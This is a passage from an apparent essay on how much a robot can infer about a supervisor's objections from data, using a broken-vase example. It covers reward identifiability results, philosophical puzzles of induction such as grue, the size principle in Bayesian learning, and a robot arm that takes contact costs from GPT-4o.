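When the new terms are summed along a trajectory, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, and the best trajectory stays the best.

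Suppose γ = 0.9 and a broken vase cannot be mended. A one-off rule subtracts 9 when the vase breaks, while a standing rule subtracts 1 at every later step. Discounted to the moment of breakage, the standing rule's penalties sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The two rules differ by potential shaping with Φ = 10 when the vase is broken and Φ = 0 when it is intact. Shaping changes the reward for the breakage from −9 to −9 + 0.9·10 − 0 = 0, and the reward for each later step from 0 to 0.9·10 − 10 = −1. The rules fit different objections, to the act of breaking the vase and to living with a broken one respectively, but they give every trajectory that starts with an intact vase the same discounted total.

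A *mask* lets the reward vary freely on some transitions and keeps it fixed on the rest. The ones that matter here are *impossible* transitions, which have probability zero, and *unreachable* transitions, which no trajectory from a starting state includes. Mending the vase is impossible in a house without glue, so no behaviour in that house depends on the reward for mending. If somebody later buys glue, the standing rule will give the robot a reason to mend the vase, but the one-off rule won't.

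The third change, *redistribution over successor states*, moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a.

Here E is the average over the next states S′, weighted by their probabilities.

### What each kind of data leaves open

The table lists the rewards R₂ that are indistinguishable from the true reward R₁ even with unlimited data. In *Boltzmann rationality*, the model of "noisily rational" behaviour, a person chooses every action some of the time and better actions more often.

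| Unlimited data | What can still change | Condition on R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | anything that keeps the same actions optimal | some function Ψ satisfies E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁ |
| Noisily rational behaviour | shaping and redistribution | E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′)] − Φ(s) |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | a mask of impossible transitions | R₂ = R₁ on every possible transition |
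| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions | R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every reachable transition, with Φ the same in all starting states |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | the same, with less freedom in shaping | as above, with Φ = 0 in all starting states |

Optimal behaviour leaves the reward most ambiguous. The function Ψ gives a new estimate of how good each state is, and the learner can choose any Ψ as long as the right actions still come out best. Demonstrations also leave out the states that an optimal person avoids. If she always walks around the vase, no demonstration includes a state with a broken one. The reward in such states can take almost any value that does not make breaking the vase worthwhile.

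A learner can infer more from the mistakes of a noisily rational person, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(b·Q). Q is the expected return after that action, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the kitchen, with b = 1 and a penalty of 5, the detour is better by 1 and the person walks through the vase 27 percent of the time. With a penalty of 8, she does so 2 percent of the time. The learner can infer the size of the penalty from these rates. If it sees only trajectories and not the policy itself, the rewards on unreachable transitions can also change without affecting the data.

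*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Noisily rational behaviour therefore determines the whole ranking of policies in the environment where it is observed, but optimal behaviour does so only in a world with one state and two actions. The whole ranking matters because a learning robot seldom finds the optimal policy and has to choose among flawed ones.

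Comparisons of fragments identify the reward completely wherever transitions are possible. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. If the supervisor prefers the transition with probability p, then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/b)·ln(p / (1 − p)).

With b = 1, if a supervisor prefers the breakage to nothing 12 percent of the time, the inferred reward for the breakage is about −2. This inference works only because the noise has exactly the assumed form and the supervisor answers the same question many times. Comparisons of whole trajectories provide less information because every trajectory begins in a starting state and never ends, so they cannot distinguish the one-off rule from the standing rule. A fragment that ends at the moment of breakage can, since it scores −9 under the one-off rule and 0 under the standing rule.

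A supervisor who never makes mistakes conveys less than one who sometimes does, because error-free comparisons show which outcomes are worse but not by how much. Suppose a supervisor ranks three outcomes that involve no chance: nothing happens, the robot takes a detour with a penalty of 4, and the vase breaks. The ranking is the same whether the penalty for breaking the vase is 10 or 100. But if the direct route breaks the vase one time in ten, its expected penalty is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the robot should take the direct route in the first case and the detour in the second.

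How much error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments leave undetermined about the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons never determine the reward's overall scale, and that in some environments they determine only how transitions rank by reward and which have zero reward. In other environments, ties also fix the ratios between rewards. For example, if doing one action twice is exactly as good as doing another once, only the scale remains unknown. For error-free comparisons of whole trajectories, they prove that shaping, rescaling and changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions are always undetectable, but other changes may be too.

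### When an action can end in two ways

Suppose squeezing past a shelf breaks a vase half the time. The table gives two rewards for this action.

| Rule | Vase intact | Vase broken | Average if it breaks 1 time in 2 | Average if it breaks 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to breakage | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Reversed | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1.8 |

In the first room, squeezing past has an expected reward of −1 under both rules. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both, and observing behaviour in that room cannot distinguish the rules. In a second room, the shelf is sturdier and the vase breaks one time in ten. If a detour carries a penalty of 1, a robot with the correct rule squeezes past and a robot with the reversed rule goes around. In a room where squeezing past always breaks the vase, the reversed rule gives no penalty for it.

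Skalse and colleagues prove that the learner can go wrong by any amount. Take any true reward R₁, any two sets of transition probabilities τ₁ and τ₂, and any target value L(s, a) for each state and action. There is always a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁ and whose average under τ₂ equals L(s, a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ. For the vase, let x be the reward if it stays intact and y the reward if it breaks. The two requirements are

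0.5x + 0.5y = −1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so every L has a solution. The action is worth +10 in the second room if x = 12.75 and y = −14.75. A robot with this reward would seek out the shelf, although its reward fits everything that happened in the first room.

The theorem covers every data source that depends on the reward only through its average for each action, which includes optimal and noisily rational behaviour. Skalse and Abate used a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1. Whatever the data, some pair of rewards that fit them is at distance 1 in the new environment, even if the transition probabilities differ only slightly and in only one state. Changing the discount has the same effect for any data source that potential shaping leaves unchanged,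 as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the one-off rule still gives a penalty of 9 for a broken vase, but the standing rule's total penalty falls to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.

These results depend heavily on allowing rewards of any size. If the chance of breakage falls only from 50 to 49 percent, making the action worth +10 requires rewards of 549 and −551. If the designer knows that each reward lies between −2 and 0, the average reward in the new room must lie between −1.02 and −0.98, so a small change in the environment can cause only a small error. At a 10 percent chance of breakage, the range widens to between −1.8 and −0.2, and the two rules in the table give its endpoints.

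A supervisor who labels outcomes removes this ambiguity. She disapproves of the broken vase and approves of the intact one, and the reversed rule gets both labels wrong. In the framework, the reward for one transition is the return of a fragment of length one, so exact labels on every possible transition leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. These labels would also distinguish the one-off rule from the standing rule, since the supervisor would have to judge both the breakage and the quiet minutes after it.

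Labels on actions do not help in the same way. In the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the supervisor labels a state and an action together, so a label on squeezing past the shelf covers both results. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, it cannot be redistributed over successor states. The learner then finds a unique value, −1, and keeps it in the second room, where the true average is −0.2. Skalse and Abate point out that such a reward matches the original only for one set of transition probabilities.

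### Units and real differences

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless in every environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied learners that observe optimal behaviour and assign rewards to states alone. They call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities or discount. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives an equivalent function, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1 and prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when their rescaled forms match.

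Amin and Singh call the choice between equivalent reward functions *representational unidentifiability* and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They also include constant rewards in this category. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all policies, so no number of observations of its behavior can rule that reward out. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an optimal agent takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse.

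*Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when the observed behaviour is optimal under several rewards that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. Examples are the penalties of 5 and 500, and "breaking glass" and "touching blue objects". Amin and Singh show that a learner who can choose the environments can eliminate it, as a later section discusses. If their definition is extended to rewards for transitions, redistribution also counts, because it changes the optimal policy once the transition probabilities change. Potential shaping counts only because Amin and Singh let the discount vary. With a fixed discount, it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

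The scale of a learned penalty matters because the robot's designer has already fixed the task reward at one point per step. Doubling every reward would not change which route is best, but doubling the penalty alone has the same effect as doubling its weight, which can change the route.

Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices over time face the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain it partly by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. A reward for each state and action has |S|·|A| unknowns, so behaviour leaves one number undetermined in every state, which is the potential Φ(s).

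A common remedy is to fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each state, for example by assuming that waiting is always worth 0. The remaining rewards then follow uniquely from the behaviour. In the vase example, this assumption selects the one-off rule, because under the standing rule waiting next to a broken vase is worth −1. If the supervisor does mind living with the broken vase, the learner still reproduces her behaviour perfectly but gives the robot no reason to use the glue. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can make predictions about new circumstances wrong in this way. They also cite work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the behaviour, so those predictions require no anchor.

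### When the learner misunderstands the supervisor

The theorems so far assume that the learner knows how the data arise from the reward. Skalse and Abate drop this assumption. Their learner models the data as f(R*), where R* is the true reward, when the data are really g(R*) for a different function g. The learner therefore infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). They call f robust to this error if every such R′ is equivalent to R*, meaning that it gives the same ranking of policies or, in a weaker version, the same optimal policies. They also require that f be able to produce any data that g produces, and that data from f identify the reward up to this equivalence when the learner's model is correct.

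| Model that the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the ranking of policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | none, as even correct data do not determine the ranking | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | a wrong value of b | any in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximal causal entropy, which adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour | a wrong weight on the bonus | no simple description |

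A wrong value of b is harmless if the learner infers the whole reward, because the error only rescales it. Suppose the person in the kitchen has b = 1, a vase penalty of 5 and a step penalty of 1, and the learner assumes b = 2. The learner infers half of each true value, a vase penalty of 2.5 and a step penalty of 0.5, and still ranks all policies correctly. But if the learner already knows that the step penalty is 1 and infers only the vase penalty, the error is no longer a rescaling. To explain why she walks through the vase 27 percent of the time, the learner infers a vase penalty of 4.5, and it will choose wrongly whenever the total step penalty of a detour is between 4.5 and 5.

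Mistakes about the environment do more damage. Suppose the supervisor knows that squeezing past the shelf breaks the vase half the time, but the learner thinks it does so one time in ten. Her behaviour shows that the action is worth −1 to her. If the learner assumes that an intact vase is worth 0, it concludes that a broken one is worth −10, when the true value is −2. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is not robust to wrong transition probabilities if redistributing reward leaves its data unchanged, even when robustness only requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. Similarly, a model is not robust to a wrong discount if shaping leaves its data unchanged. The standard models all assume that people discount by a constant factor per step, but much behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows.

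Labels on outcomes avoid both errors, because a supervisor's disapproval of a broken vase does not depend on how likely the breakage was or how the robot weighs the future. But the learner has to assume what an approval means, and a lenient supervisor may approve outcomes that include mild damage.

### From unlimited data to three labels

The theorems describe small worlds in which the learner has a complete list of states and actions and unlimited data. But the vase robot's supervisor has labelled only one kind of event, three times. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a limited data set reveals. The counts of consistent rules measured this for yes-or-no penalties.

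A deeper difference is that the theorems treat the reward as a table with a separate entry for each transition. The table does not represent similarity between entries, or features such as colour and material. The ambiguity between "breaking glass" and "breaking vases" concerns how to generalise a judgement from one entry to others, whereas redistribution and shaping concern how the reward for a breakage is spread over the results of an action or over time. Labels on outcomes settle how the reward is spread, but not how to generalise the judgement.

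The nearest formal counterpart to the unlabelled events in the vase example is a mask, a set of transitions whose rewards can vary freely. If we treat each of the 16 kinds of event as one transition, a label fixes the reward for its kind and the mask covers the kinds without labels. After the three identical breakages, the mask covers 15 kinds, which leaves the same 32,768 possible yes-or-no penalties as before. But the masks in the theorems cover transitions that cannot occur, while many of the robot's unlabelled events could happen.

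This difference determines whether more labels would help. Suppose the household owns only blue glass vases. The supervisor's labels can then cover only two kinds of event, a broken vase and an intact vase that the robot has touched. If she disapproves of the first and approves of the second, 14 kinds remain under the mask and 16,384 penalties fit. Eight of the 16 conjunctions survive, those that require breakage, and more labels from this household can't rule out any of them. If the household also owns a clear drinking glass, one label on its breakage would leave either two or six of the eight.

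This count understates the problem for robots that work from camera images. They almost never meet the same state twice, so almost every transition they will encounter is unlabeled, and they depend entirely on a restricted hypothesis class, such as functions of a few features. Skalse and colleagues note that such a restriction can only reduce the ambiguity, and they leave rewards built from weighted features to future work. They do not consider what happens when the restriction excludes the true reward, as it did for the robot limited to conjunctions.

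In the household with only blue glass vases, the eight surviving rules give the same result for everything the robot can do, so the ambiguity doesn't affect planning there. Their results differ once someone brings home a drinking glass. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to suit another with very different reachable states, and that the values it gives to the new states depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

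## Reasons to prefer one fitting property over another

Two rules can fit every label, yet one can seem much more plausible than the other. Most people would rank "the supervisor objects to broken glass" above "the supervisor objects to broken glass on weekdays", even if every penalty so far came on a weekday. Both rules fit the labels, so any justification for the ranking must come from something else. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what that could be, and psychologists have measured the rankings that people use.

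### Goodman's argument

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman first published the argument in 1946 and gave its best-known version in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the argument using an invented colour word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t.

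1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green.
2. By definition, every one of those emeralds was also grue.
3. A generalization gains support from its observed instances, and generalizations of the same form gain equally from equally many instances.
4. The emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green".
5. But an emerald that someone first examines after t will be blue if it is grue, so the two generalizations make incompatible predictions.

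Because anyone can invent more words like "grue", the same emeralds support countless other predictions. The first premise is an observation and the second follows from the definition, so a critic has to reject the third and explain which generalizations gain support from their instances.

The vase example also allows a property like grue. If the three penalties came before Friday, a rule that penalizes breaking glass until Friday and touching blue objects from then on fits all three labels as well as "breaking glass" does. But from Friday, that rule allows the robot to smash the drinking glasses.

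Goodman argues that the Friday rule's mention of a date does not count against it, because whether a rule mentions a date depends on the language. A language could have one word for what the Friday rule penalizes and another for the reverse, which is touching blue objects until Friday and breaking glass afterwards. Its speakers would need a date to state the ordinary rule but not the Friday rule, since they would have to define "breaking glass" as the first word until Friday and the second word from then on.

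A learner that prefers the shortest rule has the same weakness, because a rule's length depends on the vocabulary. David Lewis points out in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that any theory can be stated as a single short axiom if its author may add a suitable word to the vocabulary. If a designer listed "Friday-rule event" among the robot's attributes, the Friday rule would have one requirement and "breaking glass" would have two.

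### Entrenched words

Goodman's answer is that people prefer "green" because they have used it before. A class of things is *entrenched* to the degree that people have made predictions about it. Entrenchment belongs to the class, not the word, so a French speaker's predictions about things that are *vert* also count towards green. When two generalizations conflict, and each has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, Goodman favors the one with much better entrenched terms.

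This eliminates the Friday rule, but it doesn't choose between the original candidates, because people have made predictions about glass, vases and blue things for centuries. When two generalizations conflict and neither has better entrenched terms, Goodman calls both *nonprojectible*, meaning that nobody is entitled to extend either one to new cases. On his account, the robot should draw no conclusion about the drinking glass.

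Saul Kripke developed a more radical objection in 1982 from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both functions. She might reply that she follows a rule: make a heap of marbles for each number, combine the heaps and count. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made from two heaps if either had 57 or more marbles. The sceptic can reinterpret the words of any further rule she cites in the same way.

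Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses this doubt against Goodman. To find out how entrenched green is, we have to know that people who said "green" meant green and not grue, and everything they have said so far fits both. Goodman could reply that some facts have to count as clear before we can explain anything, and that our sharing a language is one of them. Dorst answers that, without a principle for deciding which facts are clear, Goodman would only be stating a preference.

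The sceptic's doubt applies equally to every rule and every learner, including the supervisor's own memory of what she meant, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer one candidate property over another. It does show that the supervisor could not remove the problem completely by explaining what she meant in words, because the robot would have to generalize from past uses of those words too.

### Similarity and natural kinds

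Quine (1969) explained the preference for green by similarity. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than two grue emeralds would if only one of them were green. Green things form a kind, and people can generalize about a property if it belongs to all members of a kind and to nothing else. Quine admitted that the general notion of similarity was scientifically dubious. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he traces our sense of similarity to natural selection, which would have favoured animals whose sense of it matched the regularities of nature, and adds that science later replaces this sense with better standards.

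Goodman rejected the evolutionary explanation. As Dorst reports, he pointed out that an animal that sorted things by grue would have done as well until now as one that sorted them by green, so selection could not have favored either. He also argued that an inborn tendency to pick out green things would need some feature that separates them from grue things, and that this feature is what everyone is looking for.

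A robot did not evolve, so its sense of similarity comes from its sensors and its training. Even a perfect copy of the human sense of similarity would not settle the vase case, because the drinking glass, the clay vase and the plastic cup each resemble the broken vase in a different respect, and someone has to decide which respect matters. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, describes Goodman's view as being that a kind is relevant for one purpose or another, and that little more can be said in general. Goodman's view suits household objects better than Quine's account does, but the purpose that matters is the supervisor's, which the robot is trying to discover.

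### Naturalness

Lewis held that some properties are objectively more *natural* than others. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. According to Lewis, what a person means or wants depends partly on her behaviour and partly on how natural the candidate properties are. When two interpretations fit her behaviour equally well, he thought the correct one is the one on which her thoughts are about more natural properties.

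This directly answers Kripke's sceptic. The woman means addition because quaddition is less natural and nothing she has said or done counts against addition. As Lewis puts it, "addition can win by default". She could mean quaddition, but only by thinking or doing something that fits addition badly. By the same argument, the supervisor who penalizes a broken vase does not have the Friday rule in mind unless she gives some sign of it.

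The sceptic can try to reinterpret the word "natural", as he did with "count". Lewis replies that his ranking constrains what people mean whether or not anyone states it or has it in mind, so there are no words to reinterpret. His answer is therefore harder to undermine than Goodman's or Quine's, but it requires an objective ranking of properties, which some philosophers reject. Dorr and Hawthorne report that these critics see the approach as a step backwards for metaphysics.

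For a robot, the more serious difficulty is that ranking properties by naturalness has little to do with what people mind. Lewis suggests in a footnote that fragility is too unnatural to cause anything, and that a struck glass breaks because of the stresses frozen into the material. If so, "breaking something fragile" would rank below rules about chemical composition, although it is probably closer to what a supervisor objects to. The ranking eliminates the Friday rule, but it favours some of the remaining candidates for reasons unrelated to the supervisor.

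*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds (1987)*, a file from John McCarthy's directory, recommends that AI evade this problem instead of solving it. Designers have mostly done so by giving robots a short list of ordinary attributes, which rules out grue-like properties without having to explain what is wrong with them.

### Pointing and precedent

Penalizing an event is like pointing at it, and Wittgenstein observed that when someone defines a word by pointing, a listener can always interpret the definition in more than one way. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discussed a version of this as the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Someone who points at a tiger and gives it a name is also pointing at a big cat, a mammal and a striped thing. Her contact with the animal is the same whichever of these she means, so it can't determine whether the name applies to tigers or to all mammals. Devitt and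 Sterelny concluded that she must also be thinking of the animal under some description. A supervisor who penalizes a breakage may have a description in mind, such as "my good glass", or she may have reacted to the crash without thinking of any category.

Lawyers face the same problem when they ask what rule a decided case establishes. In 1928, May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland, and said that she fell ill after the remains of a snail came out of the opaque bottle. A friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract with anyone, and she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held by three to two that he owed her a duty of care if her story was true.

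The legal theorist Julius Stone used the case in 1959 to show that a single decision supports rules at many levels of generality. The facts can each be described narrowly or broadly, and nothing in the decision determines how broadly to describe them. The table simplifies his example.

| Fact | Narrow | Broader | Broadest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the harm | a dead snail | any harmful substance | any defect |
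| Product | ginger beer in an opaque bottle | any food or drink | any goods |
| Defendant | a maker of soft drinks | any manufacturer | anyone who works on the goods |
| Victim | a Scottish woman | any woman | any person |

With three levels for each of four facts, there are 3^4 = 81 possible rules, all of which fit the decision. In 1935, the Privy Council applied the precedent to a man in Australia whose skin had reacted to chemicals left in woollen underwear. That result eliminates every rule limited to snails, drinks or women, which leaves four. These differ on whether the harm must come from a substance or can come from any defect, and on whether the defendant must be a manufacturer or can be anyone who works on the goods.

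One new case eliminated 77 rules because it differed from the first in almost every respect. However, both decisions found a duty, so, like penalties, they could rule out only rules that were too narrow. Courts find a rule's outer limit by rejecting claims. Stone concluded that the earlier decision leaves the level of generality open, so a later court chooses it. A robot that generalizes from one penalty also chooses a level of generality, but without a judge's training or a published opinion to consult.

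### The size principle

Cognitive scientists treat these preferences as probabilities. A learner starts with a *prior*, the weight it gives to each hypothesis before it sees the examples, and then updates it to a *posterior*, the weight it gives afterwards. For a hypothesis h and examples X, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | X) = P(X | h) · P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) · P(h′)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′. To decide whether a new event y also belongs to the penalized category C, the learner adds up the posterior of every hypothesis that covers it:

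P(y in C | X) = Σ P(h | X), over all h that contain y.

The remaining term, P(X | h), depends on how the examples arose. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2001 that learners often assume *strong sampling*, in which someone draws the examples at random from the category itself. If the category contains |h| items, each has a probability of 1/|h|, so for n independent examples

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise.

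When examples are drawn at random from the category itself, a smaller category that fits them gets more weight, and its advantage grows with every example. This is called the *size principle*. Under *weak sampling*, events arise independently of the category and someone labels them afterward. The probability of an event is then the same whatever the true category is, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The labels still eliminate hypotheses that contradict them, but the size of the category doesn't matter.

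Suppose the robot considers four candidate properties that cover 4, 20, 50 and 200 possible events, and gives each a prior of 25 percent. All four cover the broken blue glass vase.

| Candidate | Events covered | Strong sampling, one penalty | Strong sampling, three penalties | Weak sampling, any number of these penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a blue glass vase | 4 | 76.9% | 99.2% | 25% |
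| Breaking a vase | 20 | 15.4% | 0.8% | 25% |
| Breaking glass | 50 | 6.2% | 0.05% | 25% |
| Touching something blue | 200 | 1.5% | under 0.001% | 25% |

For three penalties, the likelihood is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrowest candidate and (1/50)³ = 1/125,000 under "breaking glass". If the supervisor were choosing at random among 50 kinds of glass breakage, the chance of her picking a blue glass vase all three times would be (4/50)³, or about 1 in 1,950. A robot would need a prior that favoured "breaking glass" by about 1,950 to 1 to consider the two equally likely. The assumption about sampling can therefore outweigh almost any reasonable prior.

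Human learners seem to be sensitive to how examples are chosen. In experiments that Fei Xu and Tenenbaum published in 2007, children and adults who learned a new word from one picture of a Dalmatian often extended it to other dogs, but after three Dalmatians they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. In a companion study with unfamiliar objects, learners took a word to have a narrow meaning when a teacher who knew it picked all three examples, but accepted a broader meaning when they picked further examples themselves, although the labelled objects were just as similar to each other. The similarity of objects that the learner picked doesn't suggest a narrow meaning, because the learner would have picked them whatever the word meant.

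### Why accidents differ from lessons

A robot's accidents are closer to the second condition, because the supervisor did not select blue glass vases to illustrate her objection. The robot broke them because they stood on its route, and it would have broken them whatever she objected to. If the robot applied the size principle anyway, it would treat the layout of the hall as evidence about her wishes.

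If the robot records only the events that drew a penalty, its examples still come from the penalized category, as strong sampling requires, but in proportion to how often they happen. The relevant size is then the category's share of the robot's accidents, not the number of possible events in it. Suppose blue glass vases make up 10 percent of its accidents and glass of any kind makes up 12 percent. If the supervisor penalized every glass breakage, five in six of her penalties would concern blue glass vases, so three in a row would be unsurprising. Three such penalties favour the narrow rule by (12/10)³, or 1.7 to 1, instead of 1,950 to 1. Even this small advantage depends on the absence of penalties for other broken glass, and a robot with a full log of its accidents can check whether any other glass broke.

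Strong sampling is more plausible when a supervisor is deliberately teaching. If she can choose from a cupboard of objects and shows the robot three blue glass vases, she probably objects to breaking only a narrow class of things. A helpful teacher who objected to breaking any glass would have included a drinking glass to rule out narrower properties, as in the teaching sequences of Goldman and Kearns.

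When the size principle does apply, it favours a penalty that is too narrow, which is the less cautious error. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and a detour around a drinking glass takes four steps. After three identical penalties, the robot's expected loss from breaking the glass is 25 points under weak sampling, so it goes around. Under strong sampling, the expected loss is only 0.05 points, so it walks straight through. After just one penalty, the expected loss under strong sampling was about 6 points, so the two further penalties made the robot more willing to break the glass.

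### How people weigh properties

Under weak sampling, the prior decides between the rules that fit. One of the best-known findings about people's priors concerns shape and material. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested two-year-olds in 1991, partly in response to Quine's suggestion that children learn the difference between objects and substances from the grammar of their language. The experimenters showed a child something unfamiliar, named it with an invented word, and asked which of two other things the word also applied to. One had the same shape but a different material, and the other had the same material in separate pieces.

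If the example was a solid object, such as a copper pipe fitting, the children usually chose the same shape. If it was a non-solid substance, such as hand cream, they usually chose the same material. They did this whether or not their own speech distinguished words like "cup" from words like "milk", which is evidence against Quine's suggestion. Shape and material fitted the single example equally well, and the children usually chose between them according to whether it was solid.

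By this standard, a learner who hears a new word for the blue glass vase should extend it to other vases, whatever they are made of. The same preference may not apply to penalties, because the experiments tested what a word names, and a penalty is for something that happened to the object. A parent who shouts when a vase breaks may be worried about sharp pieces on the floor, and then the material matters more than the shape.

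*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) tests whether people give more weight to narrower properties, using their ratings of how similar pairs of things are. In its model, the similarity of two things is the sum of the weights of the features they share. If priors are roughly equal and the size principle holds, a feature's weight should be inversely proportional to the number of things that have it, so a plot of log weight against log number should be a line with a slope of −1.

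Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weights from the ratings and correlated their logarithms with those of the feature sizes.

- For 15 categories of everyday things, such as kitchen utensils, birds and weapons, the average correlation was −0.43, and 13 of the 15 correlations were statistically significant.
- For 17 smaller sets of ratings from earlier research, the average was −0.63. Each of these estimates used only 2 to 12 features, so almost none was significant on its own, although the average slope was.
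- For five sets of 120 photographs, with features taken from a neural network trained to recognize images, the average was about −0.42 and all five were significant.

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies in ways that Peterson and Griffiths could not explain. A correlation of −0.43 means that feature size accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in the log weights. Because these ratings compare two things at a time, they test whether narrower features count for more, but not whether the advantage grows with each additional example.

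Daniel Navarro and Amy Perfors had earlier derived the same relationship without random sampling, in an analysis that Peterson and Griffiths summarize. They assumed that people learn features whose members closely resemble one another, which is enough to give narrow features more weight. If a robot used such weights as its prior, "breaking a blue glass vase" would start at 77 percent in the example above and, under weak sampling, stay there after one penalty or three.

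### Priors from pretrained models

Designers no longer need to write a prior by hand, because a model trained on large amounts of text and images has learned a lot about which objects break and which ones people value. Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, used such a model to decide what a robot arm may touch while reaching for something on a crowded table. Most planners avoid all contact, which can leave the robot unable to reach an object at the back.

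In IMPACT, a separate program outlines and numbers each object in a camera image. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, receives this image, a list of the objects and some general principles about contact, and scores each object from 0 to 10, with higher scores for objects that are worse to touch. In one scene it gave a wine glass 8 and a toy bear 3. The planner may push objects that score 5 or less and tries to avoid the rest. It also estimates where a pushed object might end up and adds a penalty to pushes that would send it into something else.

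The second step matters because the danger of touching an object can depend on what is next to it. Bovitz (2026), in *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe*, quotes Owalekar's example of a plastic bottle beside a glass one. Hitting the plastic bottle is as risky as hitting the glass one, because the plastic bottle will knock the glass one over. None of the four attributes in the vase example can express this, since the robot's record of an event describes only the object it touched.

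In simulation, the arm succeeded in 73.75 percent of trials with GPT-4o's costs, in 65 percent when every object had a cost of zero, and in 15.75 percent when the same planner had to avoid all contact. However, a trial counted as a success only if GPT-4o's costs for the objects the arm hit added up to less than 10, so the comparison partly measures how well the arm followed those costs. Another condition was more independent of GPT-4o, because a person chose the one or two most delicate objects in each scene in advance, and the arm could not move them by 10 centimetres or more.

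Ling and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of videos and asked which movement they found more acceptable. One comparison used the same planner with the model's costs and in a collision-free version without them. Participants preferred the version with costs in 11 of 20 cases and the collision-free version in 6, with no preference in the other 3. This is evidence that the costs are closer to typical human judgement than a ban on contact is. But one supervisor's wishes may differ from typical judgement. Ling and colleagues note that tolerance for contact may vary between people, and they list mismatches between the costs and human preferences as one of the system's main failures.

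A newer model would probably estimate fragility more accurately, but its prior would still assume that the supervisor minds what most people mind, and for the usual reason, that the object may break. The prior can't include the fact that the toy bear belonged to her grandmother unless someone tells the model.

Suppose a pretrained model gives "breaking glass" a prior of 60 percent, "breaking a vase" 25 percent, "breaking a blue glass vase" 14 percent and "touching something blue" 1 percent. Under weak sampling, three accidents with blue glass vases don't change these figures. If the supervisor then penalizes the robot for touching a blue plastic cup, "touching something blue" rises from 1 to 100 percent, because the other three candidates don't cover that event. IMPACT as published has no such step. It takes no labels from its user, so if GPT-4o gave the cup a low cost, the arm could push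 it aside each time it was in the way.

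## What trained models pick when two properties fit equally well

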